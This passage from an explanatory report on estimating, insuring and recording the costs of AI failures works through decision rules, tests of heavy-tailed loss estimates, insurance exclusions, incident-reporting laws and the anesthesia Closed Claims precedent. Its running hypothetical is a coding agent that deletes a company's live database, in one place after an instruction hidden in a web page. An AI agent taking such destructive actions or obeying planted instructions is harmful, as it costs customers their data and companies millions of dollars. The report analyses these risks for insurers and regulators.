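A decision-maker can sometimes choose without estimating the cost, the probability, or both. Under the maximin rule, they compare only the worst outcome of each option and pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose giving the coding agent access to the backups would save the software company $300,000 a year but could lead to the $30 million deletion. A company following maximin would refuse access even if the chance of the deletion were one in a billion, which is a reason not to use the rule for every decision. The rule also gives no clear answer when every option could end in catastrophe, as when a new AI system might either help cause a pandemic or help stop one.

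The break-even rule uses the cost but asks less of the probability. Access to the backups is worthwhile only if it adds less than

$300,000 / $30 million = 1%

to the chance of the deletion each year. The company doesn't have to choose between 2% and 10%, because both lead to the same decision. If its experts' estimates lie on both sides of 1%, it needs better evidence, or it can refuse access to be safe.

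This rule can also work for extinction, even though people disagree about what dollar value to put on it. Suppose governments could spend $100 billion on a safeguard, or about $12 for each person in the world. If we value each living person at $13.7 million, the safeguard is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least one in 1.1 million. At $1 million each, it has to lower the risk by at least one in 82,000. Valuing future people as well would make the required reduction smaller. Anyone confident that the safeguard would lower the risk by one in 10,000 can therefore support it at any of these values. A more precise value of life wouldn't help someone who thinks the safeguard might do nothing, because they need evidence about whether it works.

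Officials with a fixed budget can choose the safeguards that prevent the most expected deaths for the money, without putting a monetary value on lives. They still need probabilities to compare the safeguards.

Developers can also commit in advance to stop when a test shows a particular danger. Holden Karnofsky, whose proposal Carpenter and colleagues discuss, calls these "if-then" commitments. For example, a developer could promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until it has working safeguards. The developer doesn't have to estimate the cost of an attack or its yearly probability, only judge that the danger is serious enough to justify the delay. The rule protects only against dangers that someone thought to test for.

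## Checking an estimate and deciding what it can be used for

Most people who rely on a loss estimate, such as board members and underwriters, get it from someone else and have to decide whether to act on it. Six tests can help, and most need only a spreadsheet and the list of losses behind the estimate. An estimate that fails some of the tests may still be good enough for a particular decision.

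Suppose a consultant has collected 30 coding-agent failures that each cost more than $100,000, the largest of which cost $5 million. The consultant fits a Pareto tail with an α of 1.2 and tells our software company that such a failure costs $600,000 on average.

### Remove the largest loss, then change the curve

If the company leaves out the $5 million loss and refits the tail, α rises to 1.375 and the average falls to $367,000. If it keeps that loss and adds an imaginary one of $20 million, α drops to about 1.02 and the average rises to $4.4 million.

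Even when losses follow this Pareto tail exactly, leaving out the largest of 30 typically lowers the average to about $400,000. The drop therefore doesn't mean the consultant made a mistake, and the $5 million loss belongs in the data. The estimate fails the test if the company would decide differently at $367,000 than at $600,000, because its decision would then depend on a single event. In the earlier sample of ten losses, removing the largest cut the average by almost two-thirds.

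The company should then try a different tail. The table compares the consultant's Pareto distribution with a lognormal that has a σ of 2 and the same chance of a loss above $1 million.

| Given a failure that costs more than $100,000 | Pareto | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss above $1 million | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Chance of a loss above $10 million | 1 in 250 | 1 in 840 |
| Chance of a loss above $30 million | 1 in 940 | 1 in 8,700 |
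| Average loss | $600,000 | $390,000 |

Only about two of the 30 losses would exceed $1 million under either curve, so the records can't show which curve is right. If the lognormal is the better description, the consultant's average is wrong by a third and the estimated chance of a $30 million loss is wrong by a factor of nine. An estimate fails this check if two curves fit the records about equally well but lead to different decisions.

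### Find a second route to the same number

The company can also estimate the loss without the consultant's records. Using its scenario list from the first section, it gets an average of $1.05 million for failures that cost at least $100,000.

That is less than twice the consultant's figure, so the averages are fairly close. But the scenario list gives a 2.5% chance that one of these failures costs $30 million, while the Pareto gives about 0.1%. Comparing only the averages would have hidden this 23-fold disagreement about the loss most likely to close the company, so it is safer to compare the two estimates at several amounts.

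Agreement is also weak evidence if both routes use the same inputs. If the company's lawyer had filled in missing settlement amounts for the consultant and also supplied the compensation figure for the scenario list, a mistake by the lawyer would have affected both estimates. Very close agreement can be a warning sign, because two independent estimates that are each accurate to within a factor of three will be within 10% of each other only about one time in ten.

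### Ask how much of the average lies beyond the data

With a Pareto tail, the share of the expected loss that comes from losses larger than some amount M is

share = (u/M)^(α − 1)

where u is the threshold. Setting M to the largest recorded loss gives the share for which the analyst has no examples. Here u is $100,000, M is $5 million and α is 1.2, so the share is 46%. Nearly half of the consultant's $600,000 comes from failures more expensive than any in the records.

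Only 11% of the lognormal's average comes from there, so the test has to be repeated for each plausible curve. This share has no natural cutoff, but once it passes half, most of the average depends on the choice of curve, and collecting more ordinary losses won't improve the estimate much. If the average is infinite, the share is undefined and the estimate fails.

### Check that the definition stayed the same

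Suppose the consultant returns a year later and reports that the average large failure now costs $300,000 instead of $600,000, and that there are 2.3 times as many of them. This could mean that the agent makes more mistakes and does less damage with each one, but it could also come from lowering the reporting threshold from $100,000 to $50,000. With a Pareto tail and an α of 1.2, the lower threshold alone would produce both changes.

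To check, the company can recalculate both years with the same threshold. It should also make sure the frequency and severity figures cover the same event, the same party's losses and the same period. If the change disappears when the definitions match, it came from the definitions rather than the agent.

Insurance data on AI will need this check too. Trout and colleagues point out that a standard insurance definition of generative AI covers agents that carry out long plans as well as systems that produce content and wait for the next request. The average cost of "generative AI claims" could therefore rise just because a larger share of them involve agents. Insurers also haven't settled whether many similar errors traceable to one bad dataset count as one loss.

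### Compare old forecasts with what happened

AIR's early estimate for Hurricane Andrew was close to the final total, but other early estimates have been much less accurate. When Typhoon Jebi hit Osaka in September 2018, AIR put insured losses at $2.3 billion to $4.5 billion, and its rival RMS put them at $3 billion to $5.5 billion. The final total was well over $10 billion. An earthquake had damaged the same area that June, so builders were scarce and repairs cost more than expected.

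Both ranges for Jebi missed the actual loss in the same direction. Because they overlapped, anyone comparing them at the time could have taken the agreement as confirmation.

The company can ask the consultant for earlier forecasts and the final costs. If the consultant gave 90% ranges for ten past failures and only six of the final costs fell inside, the ranges were almost certainly too narrow, because accurate ranges would contain six or fewer about 1% of the time. The company can also test the Pareto curve against new losses. The curve implies that about three of the next 50 large failures will cost more than $1 million, and eight or more would be strong evidence against it. The company has to wait for lawsuits to finish before counting, because early totals are too low.

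This test can't confirm estimates of the largest, rarest losses. If a consultant has no past forecasts to show, the company has less reason to trust the stated range, though the consultant hasn't failed the test.

### What each decision needs

The company now has three estimates: the consultant's Pareto, the lognormal and its own scenario list. Whether the differences between them matter depends on what the company is deciding. The table assumes five failures a year that each cost at least $100,000.

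| Decision | What it needs | Pareto | Lognormal | Scenario list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a premium, with payments limited to $5 million per failure | Average payment | $371,000 | $370,000 | $425,000 |
| Set a premium with no limit | Average loss | $600,000 | $390,000 | $1.05 million |
| Hold enough capital for all but one year in 200 | High percentile of the year's largest loss | $32 million | $11 million | $30 million |
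| Allow a new version of the agent | Annual chance of losing $30 million or more | 0.5% | 0.06% | 12% |

An insurer with the $5 million limit could use any of the three averages, since they differ by only about 15%. It would still need a good estimate of how often failures occur. Without the limit, the highest average is almost three times the lowest.

A premium also has to pay for capital. According to Trout and colleagues, insurance rules in the EU and the US typically require enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss. If investors want a 10% annual return on that money, the capital in the table costs $3.2 million a year under the Pareto and $1.1 million under the lognormal. Under the Pareto, this is slightly more than the expected loss itself, which is $3 million a year. An insurer selling unlimited coverage therefore can't set a price from the average alone. (A real insurer would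 calculate capital for all its policies together, including losses from shared faults.)

Choosing a policy limit requires the least information, because an insurer can write a maximum into the contract without knowing α or the average, as Gen Re's insurer did in the previous section. Choosing how much coverage to buy is harder for the customer, who needs some idea of how large the loss could be.

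A decision to release a model, or to give one access to live systems, may depend only on the chance that losses exceed a threshold. Suppose the company will accept a new version of its agent if the annual chance of losing $30 million is below 1%. The Pareto and the lognormal both put the chance below 1%, so the company doesn't need to choose between them for this decision. The scenario list puts it at 12%, and the company should find out why before giving the agent access. It could start by checking whether the agent can reach the backups, which would probably settle the question sooner than waiting for more losses.

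### How insurers act without an estimate

An insurer that can't estimate the cost of AI failures can refuse to cover them. It then has a nominal maximum loss of zero from those failures and doesn't need to estimate a loss distribution.

US insurers have had standard wording for such a refusal since January 2026. The Insurance Services Office, or ISO, which writes policy forms that many of them use, published three optional exclusions for general liability insurance. This is the basic policy that protects a business when it injures someone or damages their property. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives descriptions of them from ISO's parent company, Verisk:

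| Form | Harm it excludes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under coverage for products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation, so the first two forms could exclude a claim like the solar company's against Google. The first and third could exclude a wrongful death suit. None would make much difference to our software company after a deletion, because general liability policies normally cover damage to physical property and don't count data as property. Its claim would fall under cyber or technology insurance, where a different exclusion might apply.

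Some insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial, have filed exclusions of their own. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. A filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that wide adoption will probably follow the filings, but nobody will know how wide until policies come up for renewal.

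The insurance market was still divided over AI in the fall. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies didn't mention AI. A month later, Recamara (2026) reported in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* that brokers were urging businesses to check whether their policies still covered AI.

An exclusion still leaves the insurer with some uncertainty, because someone has to decide whether AI caused the loss. Trout and colleagues warn that without good logs, it is often impossible to tell a fault in the underlying model from a mistake in how the customer set it up. An insurer that excludes only model faults could end up arguing about the cause of every claim.

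### The few policies that cover AI explicitly

A small group of insurers covers AI explicitly, with low limits. Some add AI to an existing policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses, and others sell a separate policy for failures such as invented answers, leaked data and copyright infringement. Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times the current maximum coverage, which is $25 million to $50 million per customer.

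Leung and colleagues found 14 insurance products and add-ons explicitly for AI, and concluded that insurers are sorting AI risks by type instead of simply withdrawing. Munich Re emphasizes models whose performance declines, Armilla covers invented answers and broader AI liability, and Coalition covers deepfakes and AI-assisted cyberattacks. CFC added AI to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

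These insurers also reduce what they have to estimate. CSIS describes a Munich Re policy on the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated itself. Beazley's underwriters ask customers structured questions about how they manage AI. A low limit caps how much the insurer pays for each loss, and checks like these help it judge how often losses will occur.

AI developers have much larger exposures. CSIS reports that OpenAI has about $300 million of coverage. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's copyright settlement cost five times that much and that its insurance didn't pay the full amount. In the same filing, Anthropic discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. A company that has made such promises can't use its contracts to calculate the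 most it could lose.

### Where private insurance stops

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited coverage for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, such as an outage at a major model provider, and almost none for larger ones, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. The $50 billion line, which they call a rule of thumb, describes how much loss the private market can bear, not how likely such a loss is.

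The share this leaves uncovered depends on how heavy the tail of losses is. Suppose losses from AI disasters above $1 billion follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, and we count any loss above $1 trillion as $1 trillion. If insurers paid the first $50 billion of every disaster, they would leave about 22% of the expected loss uncovered when α is 1.2, and about 65% when α is 0.7.

Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could cover the largest losses, as the United States does for nuclear accidents. Private insurers there pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. The insurers and the industry therefore know the most they could have to pay, and only the government has to consider the most extreme losses. CSIS also wants Congress to prepare a government backstop.

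Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in the prospectus for its share offering, published on October 26, 2026. It said that no single insurer may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, and that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may not either (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

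The warning in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence about the size of a catastrophe. Companies use prospectuses to warn investors about almost anything that could go wrong, partly because shareholders can sue over risks they weren't told about. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe risks. The warning is consistent with the $50 billion line but can't confirm it, because it includes no amount.

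### Are insurers withdrawing too far?

CSIS thinks the exclusions could do serious harm by slowing AI adoption, even though no legislature has voted to restrict it. Many businesses refuse to work with uninsured suppliers, so when nobody will insure an activity, the effect can be close to a ban. CSIS's main example is from 2012, when the United States and its allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Most ports require that insurance, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

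John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has a different objection to broad exclusions. He said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging coverage, so Marsh has an interest in insurers offering more of it.

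Businesses appear to want insurance against AI risks. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) surveyed 600 people in six countries who help choose their companies' insurance. More than 90% saw a need for AI coverage, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Jia and colleagues advise insurers to start testing such coverage before large losses force them to react.

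In the survey, demand for insurance was higher among companies that had already had severe AI failures. If an insurer charged everyone the same price, the riskiest customers would be the most likely to buy, and its losses would be higher than an estimate averaged across all businesses.

Trout and colleagues accept part of both arguments. They call exclusions a "healthy market correction", because insurers never priced AI into their older policies, but describe them as a market exit with no clear way back. They report an estimate that poor insurance could cost the US economy about $200 billion over a decade. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and employs Trout. The company produced it by raising and lowering an International Monetary Fund score for US readiness by amounts it chose, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

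Most exclusions are too new to provide much direct evidence that they have slowed adoption. But uncertainty about the tail is a poor reason to exclude every AI loss, because with a $5 million limit, the three estimates for our software company gave nearly the same average payment. That uncertainty is a much better reason to exclude a fault that hits thousands of customers at once, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now.

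## Producing the missing loss data

Insurers exclude AI losses partly because they have so few records to base prices on. Companies, insurers and governments could start keeping better records now. But most current proposals and laws would produce more data on how many AI failures happen than on what they cost.

### What a loss record needs

A good loss record lets someone who wasn't there work out why the loss was as large as it was. The table shows what such a record could contain for the deletion that cost our software company $1 million.

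| Field | Entry for the deletion | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Asked to clear old test records, the agent ran the command on the live database | The company, in its logs |
| System and version | Model, version, permissions and any approval step | The company and the agent's vendor |
| Amount of use | 40,000 tasks that year | The vendor |
| Assets reached | One database serving 550 customers, but not its backups | The company |
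| Itemized cost | Repairs $100,000, refunds $150,000, lost profit $400,000, compensation $250,000, lawyers $50,000, fine $50,000 | The company, in its accounts |
| Who bore the cost | The insurer $216,000, the company $784,000, and customers another $4 million | No single party |
| What stopped the loss from growing | Engineers restored the previous night's backup after 18 hours | The company's engineers |

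The record should also give the reporting threshold, any policy limit and whether lawsuits are still open. Without these, an analyst can't correct for losses that are missing or not yet final.

Public incident databases usually describe what happened and name the companies involved, but they rarely include a cost. Even dates are often missing. Records for 865 of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compared with financial filings lacked a start date for the harm. Usage data is even harder to find. Mengesha and colleagues note that we rarely know how many people interact with a particular system or how many decisions it automates.

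Trout and colleagues propose fields that cover much of the table, including the model and version, estimated losses, root causes and logs of what the agent did. They include no separate field for the amount of use or for how the cost was divided, though they leave the full template to a later paper. They would get usage data through partnerships with AI and cloud providers, which can already see how often a customer's agent runs and which tools it calls.

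Companies have to save some of this evidence immediately. If an agent deleted a database because of an instruction hidden in a web page, the page may have changed by the time an investigator looks at it. Language models can turn old reports into structured records, as Trout and colleagues point out, but they can't recover a cost that nobody wrote down.

### Two proposals for a shared database

In September 2026, CSIS proposed a two-track AI incident database at NIST, the US standards agency. On the voluntary track, companies would report incidents anonymously and receive some legal protection in return. This track is modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send that system tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year because it removes their names and gives them limited protection from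 penalties.

The mandatory track would cover severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. It would probably require a new law, which could also keep the reports out of lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests.

CSIS expects the database to provide the missing data on both the frequency and the size of losses. The voluntary track would probably provide much better data on frequency than on size. Most aviation near misses cost little, so a form modeled on aviation's near-miss reports could easily omit the cost. Anonymity also makes it hard to update a report with a settlement reached three years later. NIST could solve this by giving each reporter a random code for updating the record. The mandatory track wouldn't cover a deletion at an ordinary software company, so the company could keep its costs private.

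Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database from public reports and their own claims. This is more promising for costs because insurers know what they paid, but they don't necessarily know the whole loss. In our example, the insurer had no reason to ask about canceled subscriptions, because the policy didn't cover them. Insurers will learn even less about the AI losses they exclude, because a company that knows it has no coverage may never file a claim.

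CSIS points out that even people who are skeptical of insurers as AI regulators support better reporting. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, want regulators to require incident data in a standard format instead of waiting for insurers to produce it.

### What the law requires

Several laws already require some AI companies to report incidents:

| Law | Who has to report | What they report | Status |
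|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | Originally due to apply in August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | In force since January 2026 |
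| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as SB 53 | From 2027 |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Signed in July 2026 |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which for many systems could delay them until December 2027. Mengesha and colleagues add that EU reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their reports either.

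Neither Article 73 nor SB 53 requires a company to report the cost. A report under SB 53 must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The deadline is normally 15 days. By then, our software company would know its $100,000 repair bill but little about the other $900,000. It wouldn't have to file a report anyway, because it isn't a frontier developer, and a coding agent normally isn't a high-risk system under the EU's rules.

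The US rules for cyberattacks on listed companies are a better model for collecting cost data. A company has to file a report describing the attack's material effects on its finances, including likely ones, and amend the report later if it doesn't know them when it files. Trout and colleagues recommend similar rules for severe AI incidents. Such rules would still miss incidents at unlisted companies and incidents too small to matter to investors.

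### The anesthesia precedent

In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists were 3% of the doctors that US malpractice insurers covered, but injuries to their patients accounted for 11% of the money paid out. Their professional society started the Closed Claims Project in 1984 to find out why.

*The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) describes how the project collected its data. Volunteer anesthesiologists visited insurers, read the files on finished claims and filled in a standard form. A typical file held medical records, statements from staff, expert reviews and the cost of the settlement or court award. The database left out all names, so nobody could match an entry to its original file. By 1999 it had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organizations. The participating insurers covered about 14,500 of the country's roughly 23,000 anesthesiologists.

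Pooling the files revealed patterns that a single hospital would probably have missed. The first 900 claims included 14 cases in which a young, healthy patient's heart suddenly stopped under spinal anesthesia. Six of these patients died and the other eight had permanent brain damage. The researchers recommended giving epinephrine earlier in these cases. The claims also showed that breathing problems caused many of the worst injuries. The society considered this finding when it wrote standards requiring devices that monitor patients' oxygen and carbon dioxide.

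Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and say the project and similar efforts by insurers are widely regarded as a major cause. The timing makes that explanation doubtful. *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) combined 87 studies covering more than 21 million anesthetics. The table shows the results for highly developed countries.

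| Deaths per million anesthetics | Before the 1970s | 1970s and 1980s | 1990s and 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anesthesia was the only cause | 357 | 32 | 25 |
| Anesthesia contributed | 684 | 234 | 85 |

About 98% of the fall in deaths caused only by anesthesia had happened by the middle period, and the project didn't publish its first major finding until 1988. It could have had more effect on deaths to which anesthesia contributed, which fell by almost two-thirds between the last two periods. But OpenAnesthesia's *ASA Closed Claims* notes that better drugs and training may have helped too. In *Anesthesia safety*, Lagasse (2002) concluded that there wasn't enough evidence that anesthesia deaths had declined in recent decades, because studies defined and counted them so differently.

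If the project saved lives, the monitors are the most likely reason. According to *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries*, oxygen monitors reduced episodes of low blood oxygen by 33% to 67% in randomized trials. The trials showed no significant effect on deaths, but they were too small to detect one.

Claims did become less severe. Death and brain damage made up 56% of them in the 1970s and 31% in the early 1990s. Cheney warns that this share could also have fallen because more people filed claims for minor injuries, though lower insurance premiums suggest a real improvement. The decline then stopped, and *Closed claims' analysis* puts death and permanent brain damage at 35% of claims in the 2000s.

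The project is therefore better evidence that competing insurers will share their files than that sharing them prevents deaths. Its main statistical weakness is that the files don't show how many patients had anesthesia without being injured, so they can't give a failure rate. This matters less for estimating costs than for studying safety, because a cost distribution needs only the losses, though the project's would describe only injuries that led to a claim.

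Payment records can still be hard to interpret. APSF (2001), the newsletter of a patient-safety foundation, reported that the inflation-adjusted payment per paid claim had declined over three decades. Trout and colleagues say that the average payment rose while premiums fell. Inflation or a difference in the years covered could explain the contradiction, so a shared database should store the original amounts and dates as well as averages.

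### Learning from disasters that nearly happened

When a failure causes a small loss, investigators can ask what would have turned it into a large one. Risk modelers call this a downward counterfactual. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study of core damage, described earlier, used a similar method for near misses at reactors.

Suppose a group of companies has recorded 40 deletions of customer databases, and engineers restored all 40 from backups. Counting permanent deletions gives zero, with a 95% upper limit of about 7%. Investigators then look at each case and estimate the chance that the backup would have failed. For 30 companies with separate, well-tested backups, they put it at 1%. For the other 10, where the agent had permission to delete the backups too, they put it at 10%. The expected number of permanent deletions is

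30 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.10 = 1.3

or about 3% of the 40. If each permanent deletion costs $30 million, the possibility of one adds about $975,000 to the average cost of a deletion.

If these estimates are right, the companies had a 26% chance of seeing no permanent deletions, so their record doesn't contradict the estimates. But lower estimates would fit the record even better. If the chance of a permanent deletion at each of the 10 riskier companies was 2% instead of 10%, the added cost falls to $375,000. Near misses make the investigators' assumptions more specific, but can't replace them with data. They are most useful for showing which companies have the most to fix.

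### One flaw on a million websites

A near miss can also involve many companies at once. Suppose security researchers use AI models to check software that a large share of websites run on, and find a critical flaw. Word of the flaw leaks early, and some companies take their sites offline as a precaution. The software's developers then release a fix before any mass attack begins.

In this hypothetical case, AI helped the defenders find the flaw but didn't create it. If criminals had used similar models to find it first, the resulting attacks would have counted as AI misuse.

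To estimate what that might have cost, suppose one million businesses run vulnerable sites and attackers manage to break into one in ten of those that haven't installed the fix. All the figures in this table are invented:

| What happens | Sites attacked | Cost per site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks begin when 90% of sites have the fix | 10,000 | $20,000 | $200 million |
| Attacks begin before a fix exists | 100,000 | $20,000 | $2 billion |
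| The same, and attackers also delete the backups | 100,000 | $200,000 | $20 billion |

An insurer can use this exercise to decide what to ask its customers, such as whether they use the affected software, how quickly they install fixes and where they keep their backups. It could then use their answers to replace the exercise's figures for the number of sites and perhaps the cost per site. It could also add the cost of taking sites offline as a precaution, which companies would bear even if no attack followed.

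The exercise can't show how likely the $20 billion loss was. Defenders found the flaw in time, but a single case is statistically consistent with attackers finding such flaws first anywhere from almost never to 95% of the time. The sample is also biased because researchers announce the flaws they find, while attackers keep theirs secret for as long as they can.

### Sharing losses without revealing them

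Companies have good reasons to hide their losses. A thorough investigation can become evidence of carelessness in a lawsuit, so Trout and colleagues warn that lawyers may prefer to keep its findings secret. They suggest that insurers require a structured report before settling a major claim, and that governments change liability and court disclosure rules so that companies aren't punished for investigating.

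CSIS and Trout and colleagues both argue that AI incidents are less sensitive than cyberattacks, because knowing that a chatbot invented a medical code doesn't help an attacker. That is true of many AI mistakes, but a report of the hidden instruction that made a coding agent delete a company's data would help an attacker a great deal. The incident database's operators would have to withhold such details until vendors had fixed the problem.

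Removing names is least effective at anonymizing the largest losses, which matter most for estimating the tail of the loss distribution. Readers could recognize a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from the amount alone.

Insurers could get around part of this problem by sharing totals. The Hill estimator needs only the number of losses above a threshold and the average logarithm of their size relative to it. Suppose three insurers each report two numbers for losses above $100,000:

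| | Number of losses | Sum of ln(loss/$100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | 12 | 9.6 |
| Insurer B | 8 | 7.2 |
| Insurer C | 5 | 4.2 |
| Total | 25 | 21.0 |

The tail index α is 25/21, or about 1.2, and no insurer has disclosed an individual loss. If the insurers also shared the sum of the squared logarithms, an analyst could run the earlier test of whether the tail looks Pareto. But the analyst couldn't try a different threshold or notice that two insurers had counted the same loss. An insurer with only one large loss would reveal the size of that loss.

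Trout and colleagues say US competition law lets insurers pool claims data, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law. Agreeing on policy wording or minimum requirements for customers is legally riskier. Trout and colleagues think insurers keep claims data to themselves mostly because they hope to price new risks better than their competitors. Major cyber insurers formed CyberAcuView, a partnership to share data, only in 2021.

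### Old data and the largest losses

Trout and colleagues expect AI loss data to lose much of their value within months. If so, there is less reason to hoard the data, and also less reason to copy the Closed Claims Project exactly, because an injury typically took about five years to appear in its database. By then, a company would have replaced the model behind its coding agent many times.

Cost data probably stays useful for longer than data on failure rates. The compensation a customer can claim for lost data depends on contracts and courts, which change less often than AI models. If a record lists compensation per customer separately, a company can multiply that figure by its own number of customers to estimate what a similar failure by a new agent would cost. The record is much less useful once agents can do something new, such as move money between bank accounts.

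Even a very good database would contain few of the largest losses. Suppose insurers pooled 465 losses above $100,000 every year, the number that would put the estimated average within a factor of two of the truth when α is 1.2. In about 60% of years, none of those losses would exceed $30 million. A loss above $1 billion would occur about once in 136 years, under the unrealistic assumption that the agents and the companies using them stayed the same.
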